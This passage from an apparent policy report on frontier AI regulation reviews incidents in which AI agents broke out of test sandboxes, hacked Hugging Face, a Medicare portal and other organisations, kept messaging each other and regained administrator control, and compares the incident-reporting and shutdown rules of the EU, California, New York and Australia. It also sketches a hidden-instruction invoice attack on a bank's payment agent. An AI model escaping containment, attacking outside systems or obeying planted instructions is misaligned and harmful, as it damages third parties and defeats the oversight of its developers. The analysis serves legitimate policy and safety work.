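The first boundary is approximate. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach internally by 12 August, and Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says only that the company learned of it that month. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It began that review after the Hugging Face attack, without which the breach might never have been discovered.

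More than half of the delay therefore came before OpenAI knew there was anything to report. If the 48-hour deadline proposed by California's expert panel had applied in Australia and run from 12 August, the government would have heard on 14 August, 27 days earlier than it did but still 56 days after the breach. A reporting deadline needs to come with a duty to monitor, because a company that doesn't look for breaches will have none to report.

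The government was slow too. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at its address for security tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The agency began checking it after the weekend, confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline that evening. Anyone else who found the flaw in the 88 days between the break-in and the shutdown could have used it.

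The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute didn't hear about the breach until 19 September. That day, a member of the minister's staff had asked whether the agency had involved the institute and was told it had not. The day before, the agency's head of information security had written that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. Necessary checks took up some of the last 14 days, but some of the delay seems to have come from a wish to control the announcement.

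### What the Rapid Review recommended

The government ordered a Rapid Review of the incident, led by the prime minister's department. On 10 November it published the review's 18 recommendations, accepted all of them and said it had begun to carry them out. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes the main ones. The review recommended that the government consider requiring AI companies to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents within a set time. It also recommended exploring legal protection for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities, and considering criminal law reform for serious misconduct.

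Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes a possible new offence of "failure to prevent", which would apply if a company's model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors wouldn't have to show that anyone at the company intended the break-in. That is sensible, because when an agent breaks in, perhaps nobody intended it. Courts would still have to decide what steps were reasonable against behaviour that nobody expected.

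Threatening prosecution can discourage openness, because a company that could face criminal charges over an incident has a reason to search its records less thoroughly. OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament in October that they decided for themselves whether to notify anyone of such breaches, and that they would welcome a law requiring it. Existing Australian "limited use" rules restrict how officials can use some voluntary disclosures against the organisation that made them, and the review calls for similar protection to be explored for AI incidents. If the protection were too broad, though, a company could escape the consequences of an incident by disclosing it.

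The police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. The government has withheld the full review, apparently for national security reasons. Marles said the review showed that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections", but this is hard to reconcile with the unread email, and outsiders cannot check it. Australia also plans a regulator to enforce the new duties, but both the regulator and the duties are still proposals.

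### Other breaches and their disclosure

Anthropic also had failures. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the company disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident.

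| | Hugging Face | Medicare | Anthropic's first three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 11–13 July | 18 June | From April |
| Developer | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Cause given | Impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents, with some safeguards off | The model took actions OpenAI did not intend while looking up statistics | Misconfigured tests |
| Found or reported by | Hugging Face found the attack; OpenAI traced it to its agents | OpenAI, in a later review | Anthropic |
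| Delay to public disclosure | 3 days for the attack, 8 for OpenAI's role | 97 days | Three to four months for the earliest |
| Legal duty to report | Unclear | None in Australia | Unclear |

The duty to report is unclear in two of the columns because existing incident laws, such as California's, cover only certain kinds of AI failure. The delay was shortest in the case where the victim noticed the attack and announced it. In the other two, the public had to wait for the developer to disclose the incident.

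By 18 September, OpenAI had announced six further incidents outside Australia. It promised to publish the ready ones within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. It has also corrected its account of the Hugging Face attack. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that the company later reported limited use of four accounts on outside services and said that incidents involving AISI and the security company Irregular were separate. Dubach reasonably treats dated corrections as a good sign, because unannounced ones would be worse.

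The number of known incidents is therefore a poor measure of how often agents escape. Several came to light after July because the Hugging Face attack prompted OpenAI to look. A company that searches its records carefully and publishes what it finds will appear more dangerous than one that does neither.

The failure rate also depends on the number of runs. If two billion runs had produced 20 break-ins, the rate would be 1 in 100 million, but nobody outside the companies knows either figure. Most of these runs took place in testing or training, often with safeguards off, so they can't provide a failure rate for products on sale.

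### Bad test design or weakening containment

These incidents can be read as ordinary engineering failures, which companies know how to fix. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks, connected its sandboxes through one service and let a suspicious run continue. Anthropic described its own tests as misconfigured. After the attack, OpenAI paused some training, removed the shared service from its research sandboxes and isolated its test workloads more strictly. At first it also cut off all their outbound network access, without which an agent can't break into Hugging Face.

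The events of early July count against this view. OpenAI found the compromise, closed the routes it knew about and restarted its tests, but agents escaped again within about a day. The research agents that set up the second message board had also been trained while the first was running, so patching the service couldn't remove anything the model had learned from using it. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control.

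The incidents may also mean that containment weakens as models improve, which would be more worrying. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last. The agents involved were capable, and OpenAI says that companies must update their defences to match. Nobody has published a fair comparison in which weaker and stronger models attempted the same tasks in the same sandbox, so the later incidents could reflect greater ability, more runs, longer tasks or closer inspection of the logs.

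The two views can be reconciled. Suppose a sandbox has 50 possible ways out, and engineers have a 99 per cent chance of closing each one. An agent that can find only five of them has about a 5 per cent chance of finding at least one open. The chance rises to about 39 per cent for an agent that can find all 50, even though the engineers have done the same work. Better engineering would help in both cases, but the standard it has to meet rises with the agent's ability.

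A second barrier that failed independently of the first would reduce that 39 per cent to about 16. OpenAI similarly recommends several overlapping controls that don't depend on one another. It also wants companies to keep attacking their own defences with AI agents, because ordinary changes to a system can reopen gaps closed months earlier.

Cutting the internet connection is the most reliable of these remedies, and it suits tests, but not agents that work on the internet, as the Medicare agent did. An AGI would also be far less useful without a connection. Developers of such agents have to rely more on training and on checks of each action. A test that scored only the answer might have given the Medicare agent full marks. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, told The Straits Times (*OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*)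 that tests should examine the methods agents use as well as whether they complete the task.

The owners of the systems that agents visit also bear some of the burden. The Medicare portal was old, and the minister responsible has asked officials to move its data to a better-protected site. Other governments and companies also have many old systems that AI developers can't repair.

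## What the frontier AI laws require

California already had a frontier AI law in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But the state said the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

A government can require developers to achieve an outcome, such as staying below a maximum failure rate, or to follow a process, such as testing before release. It can also make them disclose what they know, or give itself the power to stop a model. Most duties in the enacted laws concern process and disclosure. None of the laws sets a maximum failure rate, so developers still largely decide how safe a model has to be.

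| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties apply only to developers with revenue over $500 million | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP from developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Main duties | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents | Similar to California's, but the framework must give more detail |
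| Outside checking | The Commission can evaluate a model; a voluntary code adds independent evaluators | None required, though developers must describe how they use third parties | None required; a new state office oversees compliance |
| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
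| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Power to stop a model | The Commission can have it restricted, withdrawn or recalled | None | No specific shutdown power |
| Status | Duties since August 2025, Commission enforcement since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

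### The EU's duties for models with systemic risk

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those capable enough to cause serious harm across the European market. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP belongs in this class, but a developer can contest this, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. The developer of a model in this class must test it, including by attacking it, assess and reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

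The Act doesn't specify how much testing is enough or how much risk is acceptable. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in some of these details. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies in some other way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

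Signatories must decide in advance how much of each systemic risk they would accept, and go ahead with a model only if the risk is within that limit. This comes close to requiring a safety outcome, but each developer sets its own limit. Signatories must also use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they can't find anyone qualified.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, require developers to reduce a risk or take a model off the market, and impose fines. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. By December the Commission had held these powers for only four months, too short a time to judge how readily it will use them. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

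The Act mostly covers models that companies place on the European market and largely exempts research before that point. OpenAI didn't plan to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so the Commission's power to withdraw a model would probably not have helped.

### SB 53 after its first year

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty from a company that breaks its own framework, so a voluntary promise becomes enforceable. But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that had promised to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, as Anthropic once did, could therefore legally drop that promise.

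SB 53 covers some dangers that arise before release. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The word "foreseeable" may exclude harms that nobody thought of, which is a problem in a law about systems that surprise their developers. Whether it does depends largely on whether courts require the exact event to be foreseeable or only the kind of harm, as they do in negligence cases.

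The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. An incident qualifies only if someone died or suffered bodily injury, a catastrophic risk caused harm, or a model deceived its developer to get around its controls. The deception must have occurred outside a test designed to elicit it and shown a materially greater catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion.

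Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required outside audits, a kill switch and clearer liability for harm, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). It would also have required a safety outcome, though a vague one, by forbidding the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom objected that the bill applied to models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in risky settings.

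Legislators then weakened SB 53 itself. An early version required yearly outside audits from 2030. It also let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Under the final law, a state department can only recommend changes to the definition. According to a later analysis from the California Legislature, legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, among other cuts. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

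*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the law's basic approach. According to the report, governments may entrench bad policies if they act early, but may leave people exposed if they wait. A law that makes companies reveal evidence would help governments write better rules later. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls compulsory transparency the right starting point, because detailed rules can't keep up with the technology. The institute published Howell's case against regulating AI in general, so disclosure duties have support even among people who are wary of regulation.

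SB 53 provides much less verification than the title of the Carnegie report suggests. Officials can review the documents they receive and the attorney general can sue, but the law doesn't let anyone inspect a model or order an audit. The report accepts that California needs better evaluation and must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Some of its writers have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law, including one to Anthropic and another to the Office of Emergency Services. An adviser to the project has joined OpenAI.

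California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under older laws in November. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that the suit accuses the company of misleading consumers about its safety testing and creating a public nuisance. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

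The complaint alleges that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). No court has yet tested these allegations. If they are true, a law that relies on disclosure will need stronger ways to make companies disclose.

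OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but in August it asked for a stronger SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's proposal to require monitoring for attacks by models on other organisations' systems during training and evaluation. This would address the most obvious gap exposed over the summer. It would also require OpenAI's competitors to do what OpenAI had already promised to do.

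### New York, Illinois and the new auditors

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closely follows California's SB 53. It requires developers to describe their safety measures "in detail", whereas SB 53 requires them to describe only their approach. The RAISE Act also gives developers much less time to report an incident and requires them to pay for the office that oversees them.

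The version New York's legislature first passed was much tougher. It banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed penalties of up to $30 million. Both provisions were dropped in negotiations with Hochul, after the industry lobbied against the bill. New York and California both considered requiring a safety outcome but settled for requiring disclosure. Industry pressure partly explains this, but "unreasonable risk" is also hard to apply to a model whose failure rate nobody can measure.

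Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which requires outside audits from 2028. The audits could catch a company that ignores its own framework, but they would be less useful for judging whether the framework was good enough. Auditors without access to a model's internals would also still face the audit gap that Seth and Sankarapu describe.

California has two new laws on auditing AI, described in the Governor's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. Newsom has told state agencies to speed up work on both. His November recommendations would require frontier developers to undergo independent checks.

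### Proposals from California, Australia and Anthropic

Three proposals from late 2026 go further than the American state laws.

| | California's recommendations | Australia's plan | Anthropic's draft federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Mainly large developers of advanced models | "Frontier AI" companies operating in Australia; no threshold announced | Developers of very large models that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research |
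| Main duties | Meet state standards, report incidents within 48 hours, show that a shutdown works | Control security, manage serious risks, report incidents rapidly | Test models, publish safety plans, report major incidents |
| Outside checking | Licensed organisations, throughout training and use | Independent evaluation | Evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce |
| Penalties | For legislators to decide | "Significant", with no amount announced | For Congress to decide |
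| Power to stop a model | State officials, with court review afterwards | None announced | A federal judge, at the Department of Commerce's request |
| Status | Needs legislation | Government policy without a draft bill | Early draft shared with members of Congress |

The biggest change in California's recommendations, which Newsom announced on 18 November, is that the state would set the standards. Licensed organisations would turn these into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. A developer could no longer pass just by meeting a threshold it had set itself. But the state would still have to write the standards, and the recommendations don't say how much risk is acceptable.

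The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Officials could measure that, but they would find it harder to decide when a tool has gone from helping engineers to replacing them. A limit based only on computing power would apply to both kinds of tool.

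Newsom is widely expected to run for president, which gives him a political reason to look strong on AI. He now supports a kill switch like the one in the bill he vetoed. His expert panel included Gillian Hadfield, who had co-written the proposal in *Science* to forbid some long-term planning agents. CalMatters reports that legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December, and that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

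The Australian government announced its plan on the day it published the recommendations of the Medicare review, when it had an interest in looking firmer than it had been in September. Companies would have to publish safety frameworks and follow standards that are updated as the technology changes. So far the plan only names the subjects a law would cover, and Piper Alderman lists details the government hasn't settled, including who counts as a frontier AI company, what counts as an incident and what "rapidly" means.

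Under Anthropic's draft bill, as described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the Department of Commerce about an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent danger from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The danger would also have to be large enough to cause over $1 billion in damage or to kill or seriously injure over 50 people. Only the Department of Commerce could ask for a halt, and other federal agencies could not suspend the model themselves.

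Anthropic would have to obey this draft bill, so it has an interest in the details. The bill would override some state AI laws, which would spare companies from following several sets of rules. Its thresholds are also high enough that the government probably couldn't have halted Anthropic's models over their break-ins at three organisations. But the bill would subject Anthropic to outside evaluation and compulsory reporting, which federal law doesn't currently require, so Anthropic probably wasn't only trying to avoid regulation when it wrote the bill.

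### Who should be able to stop a model, and how fast

Under California's proposal, officials could order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that worked and lift the order once the danger had passed. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. Under Anthropic's draft, the court hearing would come before the order took effect.

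If a shutdown costs a model's customers $40 million a day and a court takes three days to decide, an unnecessary shutdown would cost them $120 million before the ruling. Waiting for the court would risk a catastrophe during those three days. If that catastrophe would cost $10 billion, acting first is cheaper whenever the chance of it happening in that time is above 1.2 per cent. The two proposals would differ much less if a judge could rule within hours.

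The calculation also depends on officials being able to estimate the chance. They may have little evidence about a new kind of failure, and a company would probably challenge any order based on a guess. The European Commission has more time to gather evidence because its procedure lets it evaluate the model and negotiate with the developer first. That seems reasonable for a persistent fault but too slow for an agent that is already attacking other systems.

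A shutdown order is useful only if the developer can carry it out, and in July OpenAI took nine days to find and shut down the last version of its research model. California's proposal that developers demonstrate a working shutdown in advance therefore matters as much as the power to order one. Neither would help with stolen copies or with open-weight models that people already run on their own computers.

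### A fault in one run in a million

Suppose a developer tests an agent 10,000 times and sees no harm. After its release, the agent breaks into another organisation's computers about once in every million runs, and each break-in costs the victim $20,000. The tests had a 99 per cent chance of missing this fault. If customers run the agent 10 million times a day, it will cause about ten break-ins a day, or about 3,650 a year, at a total cost of about $73 million.

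Before release, the EU would require the developer to evaluate the model and reduce any risks it found, and a signatory to the Code would normally use independent evaluators too. California and New York would require the developer to publish a framework and a summary of its risk assessment. The developer could follow all these rules in good faith and still release the agent, because no law specifies how many runs to test. The outside evaluators in the three proposals might test more thoroughly, but they would need 3 million runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one break-in.

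A developer that reviews a random 1 per cent of runs after release, and recognises every break-in it sees, will find one about every ten days. The Code requires signatories to keep monitoring their models after release, while SB 53 leaves most of this to the developer's framework. OpenAI's suggested amendment covers only training and evaluation, so it wouldn't help detect break-ins after release.

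Once the developer knows, its duties depend heavily on where it is:

- In the EU, a signatory would have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, though it might argue that a $20,000 break-in isn't serious. The Commission could then investigate and, if necessary, have the agent withdrawn.
- In California the developer would have nothing to report under SB 53, because nobody was hurt and the damage from each break-in is far below $1 billion. New York's definitions lead to the same answer. Victims could still sue, and so could the attorney general under the laws he has used against OpenAI.
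- Under California's recommendations the developer would have 48 hours, provided that legislators extend reporting to break-ins of this kind, as Newsom asked in September. Officials probably couldn't order a shutdown unless they thought the agent was slipping out of human control.
- Australia would expect a rapid report if its eventual definition of an incident covered the break-in.
- Anthropic's draft would require a report if the break-in counted as a major safety incident. The damage is too small for a judge to halt the model.

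Suppose one break-in disables a hospital's computers and a patient dies. If this counted as a loss of control, the developer would have 15 days to tell California and 72 hours to tell New York, or 24 hours in either state if more lives were in imminent danger. Neither state's frontier AI law would let officials take the agent off the market. Under Anthropic's draft, one death would not be enough for a halt unless the government could show that a much larger disaster was near.

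The catastrophic thresholds don't cover this fault because they apply to each incident separately. The total damage would take nearly 14 years to reach $1 billion, and no single break-in would come close to that amount. Legislators could instead require a report whenever similar incidents together caused more than a stated amount of harm in a year. This agent would exceed a $10 million limit in 50 days. A widely used product would reach the limit sooner than a little-used one with the same failure rate, but it would also be doing more harm.

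## How responsibility is split among firms, agencies and levels of government

The developer in the last example built the agent, sold it and had the records to investigate its fault. Many businesses will instead buy an agent from a software firm that built it on another company's model. When such an agent does harm, each company may know too little on its own to explain why, and several regulators may each have authority over part of the problem.

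*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents undermine an assumption behind most regulation. Rules for banks or online platforms assume that a firm knows the risks of its business and can control them, because its own staff make the decisions. When a firm uses an agent, the firm chooses the goal but the agent chooses how to reach it. Microsoft, which funded the research, has an interest in the conclusions because it sells AI services to regulated firms.

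### What each company knows

The AI supply chain has three main roles. A developer trains the model and knows many of its weaknesses, but not how each customer will use it. A deployer adapts the model for a particular industry, and is often smaller and less expert than the developer. A user, such as a bank, knows its own business best but may never hear about the weaknesses the developer found. (The EU's AI Act calls the user the "deployer".) Companies may withhold information to protect trade secrets. Sometimes they have no information to share, because the risk appears only when somebody combines their products.

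Companies are already responsible for what their employees do, even though they can't fully control it. But Reed and colleagues think AI agents are less predictable than employees. An agent may confuse correlation with cause, take risks its user wouldn't take, or give a plausible but false explanation of its decision.

Like developers, users have a reason not to look for problems, because several regulators may use what they find against them. A bank that discovers bias in its agent might learn that it has broken financial rules, data protection law and the AI Act.

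### Agents under four sets of rules

Data protection law is the strictest of the four regimes that Reed and colleagues examine. An organisation must process personal data lawfully, whatever technology it uses. The Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants as suspected fraudsters, and argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The data protection regulator rejected that defence.

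British financial firms must also achieve set outcomes, and named senior managers are personally accountable for those outcomes. The duty is less strict in practice, because regulators tend to be lenient with firms that follow their guidance and know that good management can reduce risks but not remove them.

Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to take care that users don't encounter illegal content. When Ofcom, the communications regulator, investigated X over illegal AI-generated images, the Act let it examine whether X had protected people from such images on the platform, but not how X's separate Grok service had created them.

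The EU's AI Act mostly regulates processes. Reed and colleagues complain that an official can confirm a developer ran a test without judging whether it made anyone safer. They also think the Act imposes some duties that suit one industry but not another, and misses risks that nobody anticipated in 2024.

Strict liability helps victims because they don't have to work out which company made the mistake. It does less to prevent mistakes, since a bank that must pay for every error still can't repair a model it can't inspect. The bank can at least demand better information or buy a different product.

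Reed and colleagues suggest several remedies:

- Regulators could make users obtain information through their contracts. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) already requires financial firms to secure access to some suppliers' data and premises, and cloud companies responded by offering special terms. AI suppliers may resist making promises about behaviour that they can't predict.
- Governments could regulate important suppliers directly.
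- An agent could have to perform at least as well as a human in the same situation. Britain already applies a similar standard to self-driving cars. But copies of an agent can all fail together, as clerks rarely do, so an equal error rate doesn't mean equal risk.
- Regulators could watch agents as they operate, probably with AI tools, and might have the power to suspend them.

The paper also suggests that AI providers, not regulators, might have to analyse risks to the whole system, because few others have the expertise. That would give Microsoft and its competitors a large role in judging their own products. But the paper recommends that the regulators who oversee AI suppliers' customers oversee the suppliers too, which does not obviously benefit the paper's funder.

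### An unauthorised transfer at a London bank

Suppose a London bank uses an AI agent to pay customers' bills. A British software firm built the agent on an American company's model. A fraudster sends an invoice containing hidden instructions, and the agent transfers £40,000 from a customer's account to the fraudster.

The American developer knew from its tests that the model obeyed hidden instructions in one out of 5,000 documents, but didn't know that anyone would let it move money. The software firm knew that the agent could make payments, and had tested it successfully on 2,000 ordinary invoices. The bank knew that criminals sent it about 50,000 false invoices a year, but had seen only the software firm's test results. If all those invoices contained such instructions, anyone with all three companies' information could have predicted about ten bad transfers a year.

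The developer could have trained the model to resist hidden instructions better, though probably not perfectly. The software firm could have separated the part of the agent that reads invoices from the part that pays them. The bank could have required human approval for any large payment to a new recipient, which was the simplest option. That safeguard works even if the bank knows nothing about the model, so it seems fair to hold the bank responsible first.

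British payment rules would normally make the bank refund the customer, because the customer hadn't authorised the transfer. The case would be harder to decide if the customer's own AI agent had made the payment. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report for the FCA, notes that existing payment rules assume a human approves each payment.

Regulators would still have to prevent the next transfer, and each could deal with only part of the problem.

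| Institution | Its interest in the case | Where its power ends |
|---|---|---|
| FCA | Whether the bank protected its customer and its managers took proper care | It has no general power over the software firm or the developer |
| Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England | Whether such failures could endanger the bank | A single £40,000 loss is far too small |
| Information Commissioner's Office | Whether anyone mishandled personal data | It doesn't regulate the payment itself |
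| Competition and Markets Authority | Whether AI suppliers have too much market power | It doesn't investigate individual transfers |
| AISI | Whether other models have the same weakness | It needs developers' cooperation and can't order a repair |

Ofcom would probably have no role, because the agent didn't publish anything. The European Commission could examine the model if the developer also sold it in the EU, but the Commission couldn't regulate the London bank.

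The UK Treasury can designate a supplier as a Critical Third Party if its failure could threaten the financial system. Financial regulators can then gather information from the supplier, assess its resilience, and make and enforce rules for it, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026). Nine suppliers had this status by 17 November 2026, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). They include branches of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Parliament's Treasury Committee has said the government may need to add specific AI firms later, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026).

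Designation covers only the services the financial system depends on, and its main purpose is to keep them running. It would help if a model became unavailable to every bank at once, but less if the model was working normally and sometimes followed a fraudster's instructions. Mills recommends that the FCA consider asking for stronger powers over such suppliers. Without those powers, 20 banks could each report a few odd transfers before anyone noticed that they all used the same model.

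### The Commission and national authorities

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission supervises the developers of general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most of the products that other firms build on them. For banks, the Act assigns this supervision to financial regulators.

Credit scoring shows how the levels connect. If a German bank used a scoring system built on an American model, the national financial regulator would check the system and the Commission would oversee the model. If the regulator couldn't get the information it needed about the model, it could ask the Commission's AI Office, which would have to supply whatever the office considered relevant within 30 days.

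British regulators have no equivalent right to obtain information about a model through a specialist body. But the EU procedure has no track record yet, and 30 days is a long time if an AI agent is already emptying accounts. The procedure also doesn't resolve overlaps with other law. Reed and colleagues point out that a bank must satisfy rules on data protection, consumer credit and equality, which can apply incompatible tests to one system.

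### State laws and federal override in the United States

American states have written most of the country's AI laws, and President Trump wants to stop them. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which calls for a single national policy that imposes minimal burdens on companies. A president can't repeal a state law by order, but valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, which lawyers call preemption. Preemption usually comes from an act of Congress. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) gives the example of airline deregulation, where Congress expressly barred states from regulating fares and routes.

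The order instead told federal agencies to pressure states. The Justice Department set up a task force to sue states. The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband grants from states that kept them. The grants come from a fund that Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) puts at about $21 billion. The Federal Trade Commission had to explain when consumer protection law overrides state AI laws. Its theory is that a state law against biased outputs might force a company to alter truthful outputs and so deceive users. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the commission proposed a policy statement in July and that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, disputes the commission's authority to override state law.

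Legal pressure can lead a state to weaken its AI law even without a court victory. Colorado's AI Act required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems. Clubic's *L'IA provoque un bras de fer inédit entre Washington et les États* (2026) reports that Musk's company xAI sued and the Justice Department joined in. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a weaker law based on notices to consumers. Colorado had already postponed the act, so the legal challenge was probably not the only reason.

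In Utah, the administration opposed a state bill with a memo instead of a lawsuit. The bill, proposed by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The White House called it "unfixable" in a one-page memo, which gave no legal justification, according to Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump’s AI ‘framework’ order* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then defeated a sitting senator in a primary election and plans to bring the bill back.

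Other states kept pursuing AI laws. By June 2026, legislators had introduced more AI bills that year than in 2025, according to The News International's *States press ahead with AI laws despite Trump's warning* (2026). Congress has considered several ways to override state laws but hasn't passed any.

| Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in a 2025 budget bill | A ten-year halt | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025 |
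| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | A three-year freeze on laws about how developers build models; laws on their use would remain | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No new state duties on developers for risk transparency, audits or incident reports | Introduced in the House |
| Revision of the FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Weaker state laws would give way; stronger ones would stand | Outline published, without full text |

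The FRONTIER Act's sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, who also led the June draft. Trahan wrote the November revision after her party won both houses of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes.

Her revision would make the federal law a floor. If it gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but federal law would override another state's 30-day deadline. Other comparisons are harder. One state might require a yearly audit by anyone the developer chose, while federal law required one every two years by a government-licensed auditor. Deciding which was more protective would probably take years of lawsuits.

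### Expertise without powers

Governments have also placed expertise in frontier models and the power to punish companies in separate agencies. AISI tests models but can't stop their release. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a voluntary basis. The FCA and the Information Commissioner's Office can fine the firms they regulate, but seldom see a model's inner workings. Reed and colleagues found in July 2026 that the Information Commissioner's guidance on AI still covered only systems that predate generative AI.

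One reason to separate testing from enforcement is that a company may show an institute more of its model if nothing the institute finds can lead to a fine. If AISI had to pass every result to the FCA, developers might stop cooperating, unless Parliament also gave AISI a legal right of access. But voluntary testing can escape public scrutiny. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reports that a non-profit organisation sued for information about what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models in the United States.

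The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have combined expertise with enforcement without turning CAISI into an ordinary regulator. CAISI would have certified private auditors, who would have inspected the largest developers every six months with full access to their records, staff and systems. Developers could have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that CAISI would have received $300 million over three years, about ten times its present budget. The plan would still have depended largely on whether the auditors could stay independent of the companies that paid them.

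### One regulator or many

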